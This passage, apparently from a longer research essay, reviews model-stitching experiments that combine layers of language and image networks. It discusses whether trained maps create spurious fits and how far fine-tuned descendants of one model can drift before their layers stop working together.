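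The hybrids failed more clearly on text unlike the map's training data. On Wikipedia articles, the parents had perplexities of 11.3 (RWKV) and 16.2 (Pythia). Hybrids with five layers from the lower model had perplexities of 45.0 with Pythia below and 93.9 with RWKV below. An affine map fitted to Wikipedia text reduced the 45.0 to 21.7, so the original map's narrow training data caused part of the failure. Copying layers directly can't fail in this way because it doesn't use a trained map.

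Layers at the same depth didn't correspond especially well, either. Before any conversion, only 2 of RWKV's 32 layers were most similar to the Pythia layer with the same number. Experimenters therefore have to decide which layers to match when the models were trained separately, whereas with a base model and its tuned version, the obvious choice is to match layers with the same number.

### Can the map create the fit?

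A trained map can make two networks look more alike than they are. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that late layers of one small image network could be joined to much earlier layers of another with high accuracy. They suspected that the map was producing states that happened to give the right answers, rather than reproducing the states that the upper network normally receives.

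Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested this by stitching networks to themselves. Under any reasonable measure, a layer should be most similar to itself. With maps trained on the classification task, this was true for only 64 percent of layers in one type of image network and 24 percent in a vision transformer. With maps fitted to reproduce the original states, it was true for every layer. Balogh and Jelasity argue that maps trained on the task produce states that are unlike any the upper network normally receives but still lead it to the right answer.

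In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to recognize handwritten digits in greyscale and another to recognize plain patches of colour. They then joined the lower layers of the colour network to the upper layers of the digit network with a map, which they trained and tested on the colour patches. The hybrid was 100 percent accurate, although its input contained no digits. The method still worked when they replaced the lower network with random noise grouped into ten clusters. The map only has to move each cluster to a place that the upper layers associate with one of the ten digits, so its success doesn't show that the two networks represent the same things.

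Bansal and colleagues had anticipated a version of this objection. They kept their maps simple and showed that the penalty was high when the lower layers came from an untrained network. This rules out a map that can produce a good result from any input, but it doesn't address the case Smith and colleagues tested, where the noise was already sorted into classes, which is most of what a classifier needs.

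Another response is to fit the map to the other model's states instead of to the task, as Chen, Merullo and colleagues did. This helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. In Balogh and Jelasity's tests on separately trained vision transformers, such maps identified the corresponding layer only 12 percent of the time, barely more than the 10 percent for maps trained on the task. Kotama and colleagues, who also trained their map without a task, point out that Smith and colleagues got misleading fits even with such maps.

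Kotama and colleagues offer two further arguments that their map found a real correspondence. A much simpler affine map could predict about half of the variation in the other model's states. When they randomly re-paired the tokens of the two models, the correlation between the converted states fell from 0.90 to zero. These tests show that the models encode related information about each token, but not whether it concerns meaning, vocabulary or position. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) instead changes the stitching method to account for the differences between inputs that each model ignores. In its image experiments, this substantially reduced the map's use of cues that the stitched models had never learned.

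Copying layers between a base model and its tuned version avoids the objection because it requires no trained map. If a tuned layer makes the base model refuse a request, the refusal must come from the weights of the two models. The hybrid may still contain unusual states, but no one has optimized them to produce the right answer. Zhou does fit a map, a rotation, but only to check whether the coordinates have changed.

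Direct copying, by contrast, can miss a correspondence that exists. A trained map could reveal it if the experimenters fit the map to the models' states and not to the behaviour under study.

### How far can two descendants drift?

A shared starting point doesn't guarantee that models stay compatible, because enough further training could change any of the coordinates. But tuning can go quite far before this happens. The language-specialist models of Lasbordes and colleagues had each trained on about 10 billion tokens, and their layers still worked together without a map.

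Research on averaging weights provides indirect evidence. In *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of networks and compared averaging the weights of all layers with averaging only some layers and taking the rest from one of the two networks. There is a barrier between two networks if the averaged network has a clearly higher loss than the average loss of the two originals.

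For small image networks, averaging all the layers always produced a barrier, even when the two networks differed only in the order of their training data. Averaging a single layer produced almost no barrier, but the barrier grew quickly as more layers were included. In one experiment, the barrier at the end of training was 0.2 when the lowest 5 of 21 sets of weights were averaged, 1.4 with 7 and 2.1 with 11, close to the 2.3 for the whole network. In a small 12-layer language model, averaging single layers also mostly produced no barrier. In pairs of Pythia models trained on different data, the smaller models had a considerable barrier at the last layer.

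These results suggest that transplanting one layer is a weak test of compatibility. A network may tolerate a mismatch in a single layer, so a hybrid that produces fluent text with one transplanted layer could still break down with ten.

Averaging also changes a layer less than a transplant does, because the recipient's weights still make up half of the average. Adilova and colleagues didn't compare base models with their tuned versions, so we can't convert their barriers into an amount of tuning. Bansal and colleagues came closer to the question when they joined image networks saved after 40, 80 and 160 passes through the same training data. The layers remained compatible when connected by a trained map, but a direct copy might have failed.

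None of these experiments measures when direct copying between two descendants stops working. To find out, researchers could save checkpoints throughout a long tuning run, copy blocks of layers between each checkpoint and the base model, and measure how well the hybrids predict ordinary text, then repeat the test with an affine map fitted to the states. If the map restored most of the lost prediction quality, the main problem would be a change of coordinates; otherwise, the layers might have come to depend on information that the other model no longer supplies.
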